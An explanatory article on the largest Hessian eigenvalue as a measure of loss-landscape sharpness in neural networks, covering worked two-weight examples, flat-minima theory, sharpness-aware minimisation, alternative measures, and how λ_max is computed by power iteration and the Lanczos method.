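# The Largest Hessian Eigenvalue as a Measure of Sharpness, and How Reparameterisation Changes It

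## What are a minimum, a Hessian and sharpness?

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λ_max, measures how steeply a neural network's training loss curves around a given setting of its weights. It is the most common single measure of sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights move a little. Small changes to the weights raise the loss much more around a sharp minimum than around a flat one. Since the 1990s, some researchers have expected networks at flat minima to make fewer mistakes on new data. This has been disputed since *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that sharpness can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. The eigenvalue also affects whether training is stable.

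### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier typically has millions of them. Training uses a set of examples, each an input paired with the right output, and a rule that scores how far the network's output is from the right one. The training loss L(w) is the average score over all the examples when the weights have the values w. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape that has a horizontal direction for every weight.

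A network with only two weights, u and v, is enough to show most of what matters about sharpness. For an input x it outputs u·v·x. Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and right output 1, and the score is half the squared error. Then

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever uv = 1, such as at (1, 1) and (2, ½). The points where both weights are positive form a curve along the floor of a long valley. *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues, 2023) studies the general version, in which the network multiplies any number of weights together.

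The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction by subtracting the gradient multiplied by a step size η. In the example, the gradient is ((uv − 1)v, (uv − 1)u), which is zero everywhere on the valley floor and at (0, 0).

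Not every point with zero gradient is a minimum. A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby. Every point on the valley floor is a local minimum, since the loss there is zero and cannot go lower. The point (0, 0) also has zero gradient, but it is a saddle, because raising both weights together lowers the loss from ½, while raising one and lowering the other increases it.

Practical networks also apply a nonlinear function between their layers of weights. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph has a kink at zero, where the slope is undefined. Grosse points out in the 2021 lecture notes *Taylor Approximations* that ordinary calculus holds everywhere else and that one can usually ignore the kink. Putting a ReLU between u and v would not change the example as long as u and x are positive.

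### The Hessian and its eigenvalues

The gradient is zero at a sharp minimum and at a flat one alike, so telling them apart takes second derivatives. The Hessian H is the square table that holds them. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ, the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so the table is symmetric. Close to a point w* where the gradient is zero, a small displacement d changes the loss to

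L(w* + d) ≈ L(w*) + ½ dᵀHd,

with an error that shrinks faster than the square of the distance moved. For a direction q of length 1, the number qᵀHq is the curvature along q. A positive value means that the loss curves upwards that way, and a negative one that it curves downwards. If the value is zero, the second derivatives do not settle the matter.

An eigenvector of H is a nonzero vector q that H only rescales, so that Hq = λq, where the factor λ is the eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, a model with n weights has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the curvature along each is its eigenvalue. A small step of length ε from a minimum along an eigenvector changes the loss by about ½λε². The curvature in any other direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so no direction has greater curvature than the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max.

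For the two-weight network, differentiating the gradient once more gives a Hessian with rows (v², 2uv − 1) and (2uv − 1, u²). At a minimum uv = 1, and the rows become

(v², 1)
(1, u²).

The sum of a two-by-two matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, here u² + v². Their product is its determinant, here u²v² − 1, which is zero because uv = 1. So one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1).

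The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0 is (u, −v), because multiplying it by H gives (v(uv − 1), u(1 − uv)), and both entries are zero when uv = 1. This vector points along the valley floor, which is the curve v = 1/u. The curve's slope is −1/u², which equals −v/u, the slope of the vector, because 1/u = v. The loss stays at zero along the floor, so the curvature in this direction is zero. The other eigenvector, (v, u), is at right angles to the first and points straight up the valley wall.

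From (1, 1), raising both weights by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.022, close to the 0.020 that the second-order formula predicts. Raising u by 0.1 and lowering v by 0.1 is a step of the same length but gives a loss of only 0.00005. This loss is not exactly zero because the valley curves away from the straight step.

*Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) proves that a product of any number of weights, not just two, has only one nonzero Hessian eigenvalue at a global minimum. Large networks also have many zero eigenvalues. Grosse explains that they have more weights than the task needs, so some directions in weight space do not affect the loss.

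The point in the valley that training reaches depends on the starting weights. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) shows that, for the same two-weight network, the quantity Q = u² − v² never changes if gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Since uv = 1 at the end of training, λ_max is then √(Q² + 4). (The paper prints twice this value, which must be a slip, because its own Hessian gives 2, not 4, at (1, 1), where Q = 0.) Weights that start at (½, ½) finish at (1, 1) with λ_max = 2, while weights that start at (2, 0) finish with λ_max of about 4.5.

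### Why a minimum has no negative eigenvalues

At a local minimum, all the eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero or positive, and such a matrix is called positive semidefinite. If the Hessian had a negative eigenvalue −c with eigenvector q, a step of length ε along q would change the loss by −½cε², plus a remainder that shrinks faster than ε². For a small enough step, the first term would be larger in size than the remainder, so the loss would go down and the starting point would not be a minimum.

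A stationary point with no negative Hessian eigenvalues may not be a minimum if some of the eigenvalues are zero. Grosse gives the example of −w⁴, whose second derivative is zero at w = 0 even though that point is a maximum.

Some authors use "largest eigenvalue" to mean the one with the greatest value, and others use it to mean the one with the greatest magnitude. That magnitude is the spectral norm of the Hessian, which Dinh and colleagues use. If a Hessian has eigenvalues 3 and −5, the first definition gives 3 and the second gives a magnitude of 5. The two definitions agree at a true minimum because no eigenvalue there is negative.

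Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, warn that deep networks are widely thought to stop training at points that are not minima, where some eigenvalues are negative, and that researchers typically keep only some of the positive ones when they measure flatness. This probably has little effect on λ_max. According to Grosse, training quickly removes the large negative eigenvalues, because the loss falls fast in those directions, and the negative ones that remain are small in magnitude. As long as that holds, both definitions give the same eigenvalue.

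### Generalisation gap and rank correlation

A network that has memorised its training examples can have a training loss of zero and still be useless, because people want it to work on data it has not seen. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines the generalisation gap as the error rate on the whole population of data minus the error rate on the training set. Researchers estimate the population error rate on a held-out test set. Some papers, such as *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), use the difference in loss instead, so gaps from different papers are not always comparable.

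To test whether sharper networks have larger gaps, a researcher trains many networks, measures both quantities for each, and compares the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, τ. A pair of networks counts as an agreement if the sharper one has the larger gap, and as a disagreement if it has the smaller gap. With no ties, τ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. For example, if three networks have sharpness 10, 20 and 30 and gaps of 2, 5 and 4 percentage points, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = ⅓. The value is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if the quantities are unrelated.

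A positive τ is weak evidence of causation. Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that depends on the number of layers in a network and is otherwise random. Among the networks they trained, this measure would reach a τ of 0.362 even though it contains no information about the minimum.

### Flat minima and short descriptions

The reason for expecting flat minima to generalise comes from information theory. The principle of minimum description length is to prefer, among explanations that fit the data, those that take fewer bits to write down. Part of the reason is that only a limited number of networks can be described in, say, a thousand bits, so if one of them fits a large body of data, the fit is unlikely to be luck.

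Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had applied the principle to the weights of neural networks in 1993. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber then connected it to the shape of the loss, first in a conference paper and at greater length in *Flat Minima* (1997). By a flat minimum they meant a large connected region of weight space over which the error hardly changes. The weights at a sharp minimum have to be written with many digits, because a small rounding error spoils the fit, whereas many of the weights at a flat minimum need only a few. The network at a flat minimum therefore has a shorter description, so it is simpler in this sense and ought to overfit less.

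The second-order formula shows how curvature affects the precision needed to specify a minimum. If the loss at the minimum is zero and we tolerate a loss of up to E, we can move a distance of √(2E/λ) along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ before reaching the limit. If the curvature is a hundred times greater, this distance is ten times smaller, so the position along that direction must be specified to one more decimal digit.

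In their conference paper *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training method that searches for flat minima. Around each acceptable weight vector, they considered the largest box, with edges parallel to the weight axes, in which the error stays within a tolerable level. If Δᵢ is half the box's width along weight i, the weights take about Σ(−log Δᵢ) bits to describe, and the method minimises the training error plus a multiple of that sum. In one test, they trained ten pairs of small networks on 200 noisy points from a task where the best possible classifier would misclassify 9.27% of new cases. Conventional training gave error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that figure, while the new method gave rates 0.00 to 0.25 points above it.

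That is a large improvement, but on a very small problem. Flatness may not be the cause, because the method also switched off all but one of the hidden units (the intermediate nodes of the network), and a smaller network might have done as well however its loss curved. The theoretical argument assumes, among other things, that every minimum of the training error lies close to weights that are probable given the true relation between inputs and outputs. If that is false, the flatness of the training loss may be a poor guide to performance on new data. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) adds that this is a less direct use of the principle than the standard one, which looks for the shortest description of the data.

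Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's measure, the number of bits needed to describe the weights, depends on the room for error in every weight, whereas λ_max measures curvature only in the steepest direction. One very steep direction adds only a few bits to the total, while moderate curvature in a million directions adds a great many. They also required "equal flatness", meaning that the permitted change in each weight within the box should disturb the output by the same amount. They argued that, for a box of given volume, this condition is necessary for the shortest expected description.

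## Why is the largest eigenvalue used to measure sharpness?

Researchers use λ_max because it determines the most the loss can rise when the weights move a small, fixed distance from a minimum. For example, *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) states its main theorem about flat minima as a bound on λ_max.

### The worst rise within a small ball

The displacements d of length at most ρ from a minimum w* fill a ball of radius ρ around w*. By the second-order formula, each displacement raises the loss by ½dᵀHd, plus a remainder of order ρ³.

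Let q₁, …, qₙ be the eigenvectors of H, each of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. We can write any displacement as d = a₁q₁ + … + aₙqₙ, and its squared length is a₁² + … + aₙ². Multiplying d by H multiplies each part by its own eigenvalue, which gives

½dᵀHd = ½(λ₁a₁² + … + λₙaₙ²).

No eigenvalue is larger than λ_max, so putting λ_max in place of each one can only increase the sum:

½dᵀHd ≤ ½λ_max(a₁² + … + aₙ²) ≤ ½ρ²λ_max.

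A step of length ρ along the eigenvector for λ_max reaches this limit, so the worst-case rise is ½ρ²λ_max, up to the remainder of order ρ³.

At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, λ_max is 2. For ρ = 0.1, the formula predicts a worst-case rise of ½ × 0.01 × 2 = 0.0100. The steepest direction is (1, 1)/√2, and a step of 0.1 along it takes both weights to about 1.0707. Their product is 1.1464, so the loss there is ½ × 0.1464², or about 0.0107. No other step of that length raises the loss more, so the true worst-case rise is 7% above the prediction. The excess is 0.7% for ρ = 0.01 and 83% for ρ = 1.

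### Keskar's ε-sharpness

The measure that brought sharpness back into wide discussion does not mention eigenvalues. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, judged the eigenvalues of a large network too expensive to compute, so they searched for the highest loss near the trained weights instead. Their sharpness is

100 × (max L(w + d) − L(w)) / (1 + L(w)),

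where the maximum is over a box in which weight i may move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1) either way. They set ε to 0.001 or 0.0005. With ε = 0.001, a weight of 0 may move by 0.001 and a weight of 9 by 0.01, so the box makes some allowance for the size of the weights. The denominator has almost no effect when the training loss is near zero, and it halves the result when the loss is 1. The search stopped after ten steps of a standard optimiser, so the published values are lower bounds on the true maximum.

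Dinh and colleagues simplified this definition by replacing the box with a ball of radius ε. They showed that, without the factor of 100, the second-order formula then gives a sharpness of ε²λ_max / (2(1 + L)) at a minimum of the loss. If the loss L there is zero, this equals the worst-case rise derived above.

The link with λ_max is looser for the original box. Suppose each of n weights may move by up to b in either direction. The box contains a ball of radius b and fits inside a ball of radius b√n, the distance from its centre to a corner. The worst-case rise therefore lies between ½b²λ_max and ½nb²λ_max, so for a million weights the upper limit is a million times the lower. If only one eigenvalue is nonzero, the rise equals the lower limit when its eigenvector points along a single weight, and the upper limit when the eigenvector is spread evenly over all the weights. Two networks with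 the same λ_max can therefore have very different values of Keskar's measure.

### SAM's objective

Foret and colleagues built a training method around the worst-case rise in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, by minimising

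max L(w + d) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ρ.

Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* that SAM's objective is the training loss L(w) plus the worst-case rise in loss within distance ρ of w. At a minimum of L, this rise is about ½ρ²λ_max.

The two-weight network has zero loss at both (1, 1) and (2, ½), so the ordinary training objective does not favour either. The value of λ_max is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½). With ρ = 0.1, SAM's objective is about 0.011 at (1, 1) and 0.022 at (2, ½), so it favours (1, 1).

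*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) proves a general version of this result for losses whose minima form a smooth surface, as they do along the valley floor. Weights that come close enough to minimising SAM's objective have nearly the smallest λ_max on that surface. They must come very close, because the objective differs between minima only by amounts of order ρ², which is 0.0025 when ρ = 0.05. An optimiser whose error is much larger than that might not end up at a flatter minimum.

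### Away from a minimum

All of this assumes that the gradient g is zero. When it isn't, a step of length ρ along the gradient raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖, before accounting for curvature. The curvature term, ½ρ²λ_max, shrinks faster as ρ decreases, so the gradient term dominates in a small enough ball. The two are equal when ‖g‖ = ½ρλ_max.

At the point (1.1, 1.1) in the two-weight network, a little way up the valley wall, the gradient has length 0.33 and λ_max is 2.63. With ρ = 0.1, the gradient term is 0.033 and the curvature term is 0.013. The true worst-case rise is 0.047. With ρ = 0.01, the gradient term is about 25 times the curvature term.

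*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) concludes that worst-case sharpness with a small radius captures different properties near a minimum and away from one. If only one of two networks stopped training early, the difference in their worst-case sharpness may mostly reflect how far each was from a minimum. A researcher can avoid this by computing λ_max directly from the Hessian, but away from a minimum ½ρ²λ_max is not the worst-case rise.

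### The step that SAM takes

Finding the worst point in the ball exactly at every training step would take too much computation. SAM instead uses a linear approximation of the loss, under which the worst point is w + ρg/‖g‖, a step of length ρ from w in the direction of the gradient g. SAM computes the gradient at this point and subtracts η times that gradient from the original weights w. It ignores how the point shifts as w changes, because accounting for this would require second derivatives.

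SAM's uphill step follows the gradient, which can point far from the direction in which a step of the same length would raise the loss most. For example, the loss 5a² + ½b² has a Hessian with eigenvalues 10 and 1. At a = 0.001, b = 0.1, its gradient is (0.01, 0.1), which points almost entirely along b, the flatter direction. With ρ = 1, SAM's uphill step raises the loss by about 0.65, while a step of the same length along a raises it by about 5.0.

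The gradient at the uphill point, however, is about (1.0, 1.1), which leans much further towards the steep direction. A step of length 1 from the starting point along this gradient raises the loss by 2.6. SAM uses this second gradient for its update, so it moves away from the high-loss region more directly than plain gradient descent would. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, prove that this improvement holds generally for long enough steps if the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues and the two gradients are not parallel. They also prove that some combination of the two gradients does better still. In their plots of the loss around a ResNet-18 image classifier during training, SAM's direction was often inaccurate, and its accuracy varied widely.

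Over many steps, SAM may still reduce λ_max. Wen and colleagues prove that when SAM uses the whole training set at every step, the gradient gradually lines up with the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue, and the weights then move along the surface of minima towards smaller λ_max. The proof requires a small ρ and step size, and a largest eigenvalue strictly greater than the next one. When SAM uses one training example at a time, it reduces the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the eigenvalues.

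Practical training uses batches of intermediate size, for which the gradient may not line up with the direction of greatest curvature. *X-SAM* (2026) shows that if the two are nearly at right angles, SAM's step has very little effect on λ_max. An improvement from SAM is therefore not in itself evidence that a smaller λ_max helps.

### The trace and the average rise

The trace describes what happens under random changes rather than the worst one. Suppose we choose a direction at random and take a step of length ρ from a minimum. On average, the squared length divides equally among the n eigenvectors, so each aᵢ² averages ρ²/n. The average rise is then

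½(λ₁ + … + λₙ) × ρ²/n = ρ² × trace / (2n).

For small steps of a fixed length from a minimum, the average rise in loss depends on the mean eigenvalue, trace/n, and the worst-case rise depends on the largest eigenvalue. In a network with a million weights and a single nonzero eigenvalue, the worst step raises the loss a million times as much as the average step.

Which of two minima is sharper can depend on which of the two measures is used. Suppose a loss with three weights has one minimum with eigenvalues (10, 0, 0) and another with eigenvalues (6, 6, 6).

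| Measure | (10, 0, 0) | (6, 6, 6) | Sharper minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 10 | 6 | (10, 0, 0) |
| Worst rise for ρ = 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.030 | (10, 0, 0) |
| Trace | 10 | 18 | (6, 6, 6) |
| Average rise for ρ = 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.030 | (6, 6, 6) |
| Sum of squared eigenvalues | 100 | 108 | (6, 6, 6) |
| Determinant | 0 | 216 | (6, 6, 6) |
| Volume where the rise is below 0.03 | infinite | 0.0042 | (6, 6, 6) |

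Only the worst-case measures rank (10, 0, 0) as the sharper minimum. That ranking is more useful if an adversary could choose the change to the weights. If the change were random noise, (6, 6, 6) would be the more fragile minimum.

Theory gives some reason to prefer the trace. According to Wen and colleagues, the generalisation guarantee that motivates SAM depends on the average rise in loss, and the worst-case rise appears only because it is never smaller than the average. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that in most earlier experiments comparing the two, the worst-case rise correlated better with generalisation.

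The trace can also be misleading away from a minimum, because negative eigenvalues cancel positive ones. Tahmasebi and colleagues give the example ½(x² − y²), whose Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1 everywhere. Its trace is zero, the same as for a completely flat loss. They propose using the sum of squared eigenvalues instead, which is 2 here.

### The determinant and the volume

The determinant of the Hessian, or the product of its eigenvalues, is closely connected to the size of the low-loss region, by which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness. Under the second-order formula, the points where the loss rises by less than E form an ellipsoid that extends √(2E/λᵢ) from the minimum along eigenvector i. Multiplying these lengths together gives

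volume = Vₙ × (2E)^(n/2) / √(determinant),

where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. For (6, 6, 6) and E = 0.03, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius 0.1, with a volume of 0.0042.

When a network has many weights, small differences in the width of a minimum make enormous differences to its volume. Doubling the width in all N directions multiplies the volume by 2^N (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*). Some researchers think this is why training tends to find flat minima, which occupy far more of the weight space than sharp ones.

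The formula fails if any eigenvalue is zero, as some are in most large networks, because the determinant is then zero and the ellipsoid is infinitely long. In the two-weight network, the true low-loss region is the strip between the curves uv = 1 − √(2E) and uv = 1 + √(2E). At a given u, its width is 2√(2E)/u, which shrinks so slowly as u grows that the total area is infinite. The points (1, 1) and (2, ½) lie in the same strip, so its area cannot be used to distinguish them. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected region of low loss around every minimum has infinite volume, provided that neither layer's weights are all zero.

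One remedy is to multiply only the nonzero eigenvalues. Tahmasebi and colleagues recommend the determinant because it stays the same when we multiply u by a number and divide v by the same number, and they explain in a footnote that by "determinant" they mean the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. These two quantities differ in the two-weight network. The true determinant is unaffected by the rescaling, but it is zero at every minimum, so it can't be used to compare how flat the minima are. The product of the nonzero eigenvalues is u² + v², which equals λ_max and changes under the rescaling.

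To make the region measurable, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) counts only points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without the loss, or another measure of changed behaviour, exceeding a threshold. This region can still be infinite. In one set of digit images, some pixels were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value. The paper therefore also measures the region by the probability that randomly initialised weights would fall inside it, which is always finite.

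Estimating the volume is also difficult. The basic method sends out straight lines in random directions, records the distance r at which each one leaves the region, and averages rⁿ. With a million weights, a line that is 1% longer than another counts for about 10^4321 times as much, so the result depends almost entirely on rare, very flat directions that a small sample will miss. Scherlis and Belrose show that the basic estimate is very likely to be millions of orders of magnitude too small, and they improve it by sampling flat directions more often. By comparison, λ_max is always finite, and zero eigenvalues do not affect it.

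### What one eigenvalue leaves out

The largest eigenvalue does not measure how many other directions are steep. A minimum with eigenvalues (10, 0, 0) has the same λ_max as one with (10, 10, 10). Keskar and colleagues describe sharp minima as having a significant number of large eigenvalues, but their main measure finds only the largest rise in the loss. To check that a high value did not come from a tiny set of directions, they repeated the measurement in random 100-dimensional slices of the weight space. They found that around sharp minima the loss rose steeply in only a small part of the space, such as 5% of its dimensions, and was relatively flat in most other directions.

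Second derivatives at a point also don't determine the loss further away. For example, the one-weight losses w⁴ and 0.1w² both have a minimum at w = 0, where their second derivatives are 0 and 0.2, so the minimum of w⁴ is flatter as measured by λ_max. This ranking holds for a step of 0.1, which raises w⁴ by 0.0001 and 0.1w² by 0.001. But a step of 1 raises w⁴ by 1 and 0.1w² by only 0.1. The ranking reverses at a distance of about 0.32.

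A finite-scale version of λ_max accounts for this. We step a distance σ forwards and backwards along a direction, add the two rises in loss, and divide by σ². The measure is the largest result over all directions. Stepping both ways cancels the effect of the gradient. At (1, 1) in the two-weight network with σ = 0.1, the rises along (1, 1)/√2 are 0.0107 and 0.0093, which gives 2.00, very close to λ_max.

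Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, measured sharpness using versions of λ_max and the trace that take larger steps for larger weights. They combined each sharpness measure with a measure of the network's complexity and tested how well the pair explained differences in generalisation. The overall step size typically mattered much more than the choice between λ_max and the trace. Measures with larger steps often explained the differences substantially better, and those based on second derivatives alone sometimes failed. If these results hold widely, the main weakness of λ_max is that it describes too small a neighbourhood, and replacing it with the trace would not help much.

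Some researchers now report several measures together. For a set of transformers, *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) reports λ_max, the trace divided by the number of weights, and a curve of the loss along a line through the trained weights. But λ_max, unlike the trace and the volume, determines whether gradient descent is stable on a quadratic loss. With step size η, gradient descent becomes unstable when λ_max exceeds 2/η.

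## How is the largest eigenvalue computed, and how far can the number be trusted?

The Hessian of the two-weight network has four entries, while that of ResNet-50, a common image classifier with about 23 million weights, has about 530 trillion and would take up 2 petabytes. Finding all the eigenvalues of an n-by-n matrix also takes time proportional to n³. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) say in *PyHessian* that such figures led people to believe, mistakenly, that Hessian calculations are infeasible for large networks. Their software finds λ_max by multiplying H by a series of vectors, without ever writing out the matrix. Each product takes about as much computation as one or two gradients.

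### Hessian-vector products

The product of the Hessian H and a fixed vector z, which has one entry for each weight, can be computed by differentiating twice. Differentiating the loss L gives the gradient g, and the dot product g·z is a single number that depends on the weights. Differentiating that number with z held constant gives Hz, because entry i of the result is the sum over j of zⱼ ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ, which is row i of the Hessian multiplied by z.

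For the two-weight network and z = (1, 0), g·z is (uv − 1)v. Its derivatives with respect to u and v are v² and 2uv − 1, which equal ¼ and 1 at (2, ½). These derivatives form the first column of H, and computing them doesn't require the second column.

Backpropagation computes gradients by applying the chain rule backwards through the network. A Hessian-vector product requires running backpropagation twice, and the second run also goes back through the calculations of the first. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) gives a time of about 5 seconds for one product with ResNet-50 and 128 images on an Apple computer's CPU.

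One can also avoid second derivatives by comparing the gradients at two nearby points:

Hz ≈ (g(w + εz) − g(w − εz)) / 2ε.

This finite-difference method needs only two ordinary gradients, but the answer depends on the choice of ε.

### Power iteration

The simplest way to get λ_max from these products is power iteration:

1. Choose a random vector z of length 1.
2. Compute Hz.
3. Record z·Hz, the curvature along z, as the current estimate.
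4. Divide Hz by its length to get the next z, and go back to step 2.

Each multiplication by H scales the part of z along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest and eventually dominates.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 10 and 9 and z starts with equal parts of their eigenvectors. Each step multiplies the ratio of the second part to the first by 0.9, so after 44 steps the ratio is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. The eigenvalue estimate converges faster because its error depends on the square of this ratio. The estimate starts at 9.5 and reaches 9.89 after 10 steps and 9.9999 after 44.

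Power iteration can start from a random vector. In a network with a million weights, that vector's component along the top eigenvector is typically about a thousandth of its length. If the top eigenvalue were 10 and all the others were 9, it would take about 110 steps before the rest of the vector was only 1% as long as that component. Most eigenvalues of a real network are much closer to zero, so the components along their eigenvectors become negligible within a few steps.

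Stopping early gives too low a value, since no direction has a curvature above λ_max. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* stops the iteration after 15 steps, or sooner if the estimate changes by less than 0.1%. In the example with 10 and 9, that rule would stop at about 9.96, an error of about 0.4%, or four times the tolerance. The length of Hz − λz, where λ is the current estimate, is a useful check because some eigenvalue always lies within that distance of λ, though it may not be the largest one.

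When tracking λ_max during training, starting from the previously computed eigenvector avoids most of the Hessian-vector products. *Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) proves that this eigenvector turns only slightly when the weights move a short way, provided that the two largest eigenvalues are well separated. In a four-layer transformer small enough for exact computation, it usually turned by less than 6 degrees per training step. Five products per training step then gave accurate estimates, while random starts were less accurate even with 20. The paper also tracks λ_max in transformers with up to 3 billion weights, but has no exact values to check those estimates against.

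### The Lanczos method

The Lanczos method uses all the vectors computed so far, whereas power iteration uses only the latest. At each step, it multiplies the latest vector by H, subtracts the parts that lie along the earlier vectors, and scales what remains to length 1. After m steps, there are m orthogonal vectors q₁, …, q_m, and the numbers qᵢ·Hqⱼ form an m-by-m matrix. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the greatest curvature in any direction that combines these vectors, so it is at least as good an estimate as power iteration gives with the same starting vector and number of products.

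With eigenvalues 10 and 9 and the same equal start, two Lanczos steps give a small matrix with rows (9.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 9.5), whose eigenvalues are exactly 10 and 9. In the case with a million weights, power iteration needs about 110 steps. A standard bound shows that about 20 Lanczos steps are enough in that case if the other eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 9.

Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular to each other, and the small matrix then acquires false copies of eigenvalues, known as ghosts. The version in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) prevents this by subtracting from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones. This requires storing every vector, and for ResNet-50, 100 vectors take up about 9 gigabytes. Ghosts matter more for counting eigenvalues than for finding the largest.

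### When the answer is negative

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of greatest magnitude, which may be negative if training has not reached a minimum. If the eigenvalues are −5 and 3, the estimate converges to −5 rather than to the largest eigenvalue, 3. A program that records the length of Hz instead of z·Hz, where H is the Hessian and z is the current unit vector, would report 5, which looks like an ordinary sharpness value.

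Shifting the matrix fixes this problem. Adding 5 to each diagonal entry of H raises every eigenvalue by 5 and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so the eigenvalues become 0 and 8. Power iteration now finds 8, and subtracting 5 gives the correct answer, 3. The shift needs no extra Hessian-vector products, because (H + 5I)z = Hz + 5z, where I is the identity matrix. *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2021) runs power iteration on I − ηH, which is a similar change made for another purpose.

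A shift at least as large in magnitude as the most negative eigenvalue always works, but a needlessly large one slows the iteration. For example, adding 100 to eigenvalues of 10 and 9 gives 110 and 109, which raises the number of steps needed to reach 1% from 44 to about 500.

If the two extreme eigenvalues have the same magnitude, power iteration does not converge. At the saddle point (0, 0) of the two-weight network, the Hessian has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0) and eigenvalues 1 and −1. Starting from (1, 0), the vector alternates between (0, −1) and (1, 0), and the estimate is 0 at every step.

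*Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) reports that power iteration rarely returned a negative eigenvalue. The Lanczos method can find both ends of the spectrum, and *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a study of language model fine-tuning, uses it for that reason. The user still has to specify which end to compute. SciPy's Lanczos routine returns the eigenvalues of greatest magnitude by default, so *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (2019) sets an option that selects those of greatest signed value.

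### Which loss has this curvature?

Researchers often compute λ_max for a slightly different loss from the one they trained on, so even an exact value may not measure the sharpness of the training loss. The most common difference is that they use only some of the training examples. The full Hessian is the average of the Hessians for single examples, and averaging tends to lower the largest eigenvalue. If one example has curvature 10 along the first weight only, and another has curvature 10 along the second weight only, λ_max is 10 for each example but 5 for the two together. The average λ_max over random subsets is never below λ_max for the full set, so small subsets tend to overestimate sharpness.

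The number of examples needed depends on the task. *Learning Rate Matters* found that about 500 training samples gave a stable estimate for fine-tuning. For language models, *WinQ* (2026) used 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used 30 times as much data on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, and saw no meaningful change in the overall distribution of eigenvalues. This is weaker evidence about λ_max, since a single eigenvalue could move without visibly changing the distribution.

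All the Hessian-vector products in a run must use the same examples, or H changes between steps. *Momentum Streams* drew its batches once and reused them for every model, which also makes comparisons between the models fairer. But these were validation batches, and trained weights may not be at a minimum of the validation loss.

Data augmentation, such as randomly cropping and flipping images, causes a similar difficulty. Switching it off gives the Hessian of a loss that training did not minimise, while leaving it on produces new images, and so a new H, for every Hessian-vector product. A researcher can avoid both problems by generating one set of augmented images and using it for every product.

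Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, usually matters less. If it enters the loss as ½γ‖w‖², it adds γ to every eigenvalue. A γ of 0.0005 barely changes a λ_max of 50, although it turns every zero eigenvalue into 0.0005. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the loss excludes the decay term, the limit for stable gradient descent is 2/η − γ instead of 2/η. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 199.9 instead of 200.

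### Numerical precision and kinks

The finite-difference method is inaccurate if ε is too large or too small. If the step is too large, the change in curvature along it causes an error that grows as ε². If the step is too small, the two gradients are almost equal, and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error, which grows as 1/ε. Granziol and Juarev calculate that the best ε is between 0.001 and 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic, with typical errors of about 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the best ε is about 0.1 and the errors are about a thousand times larger.

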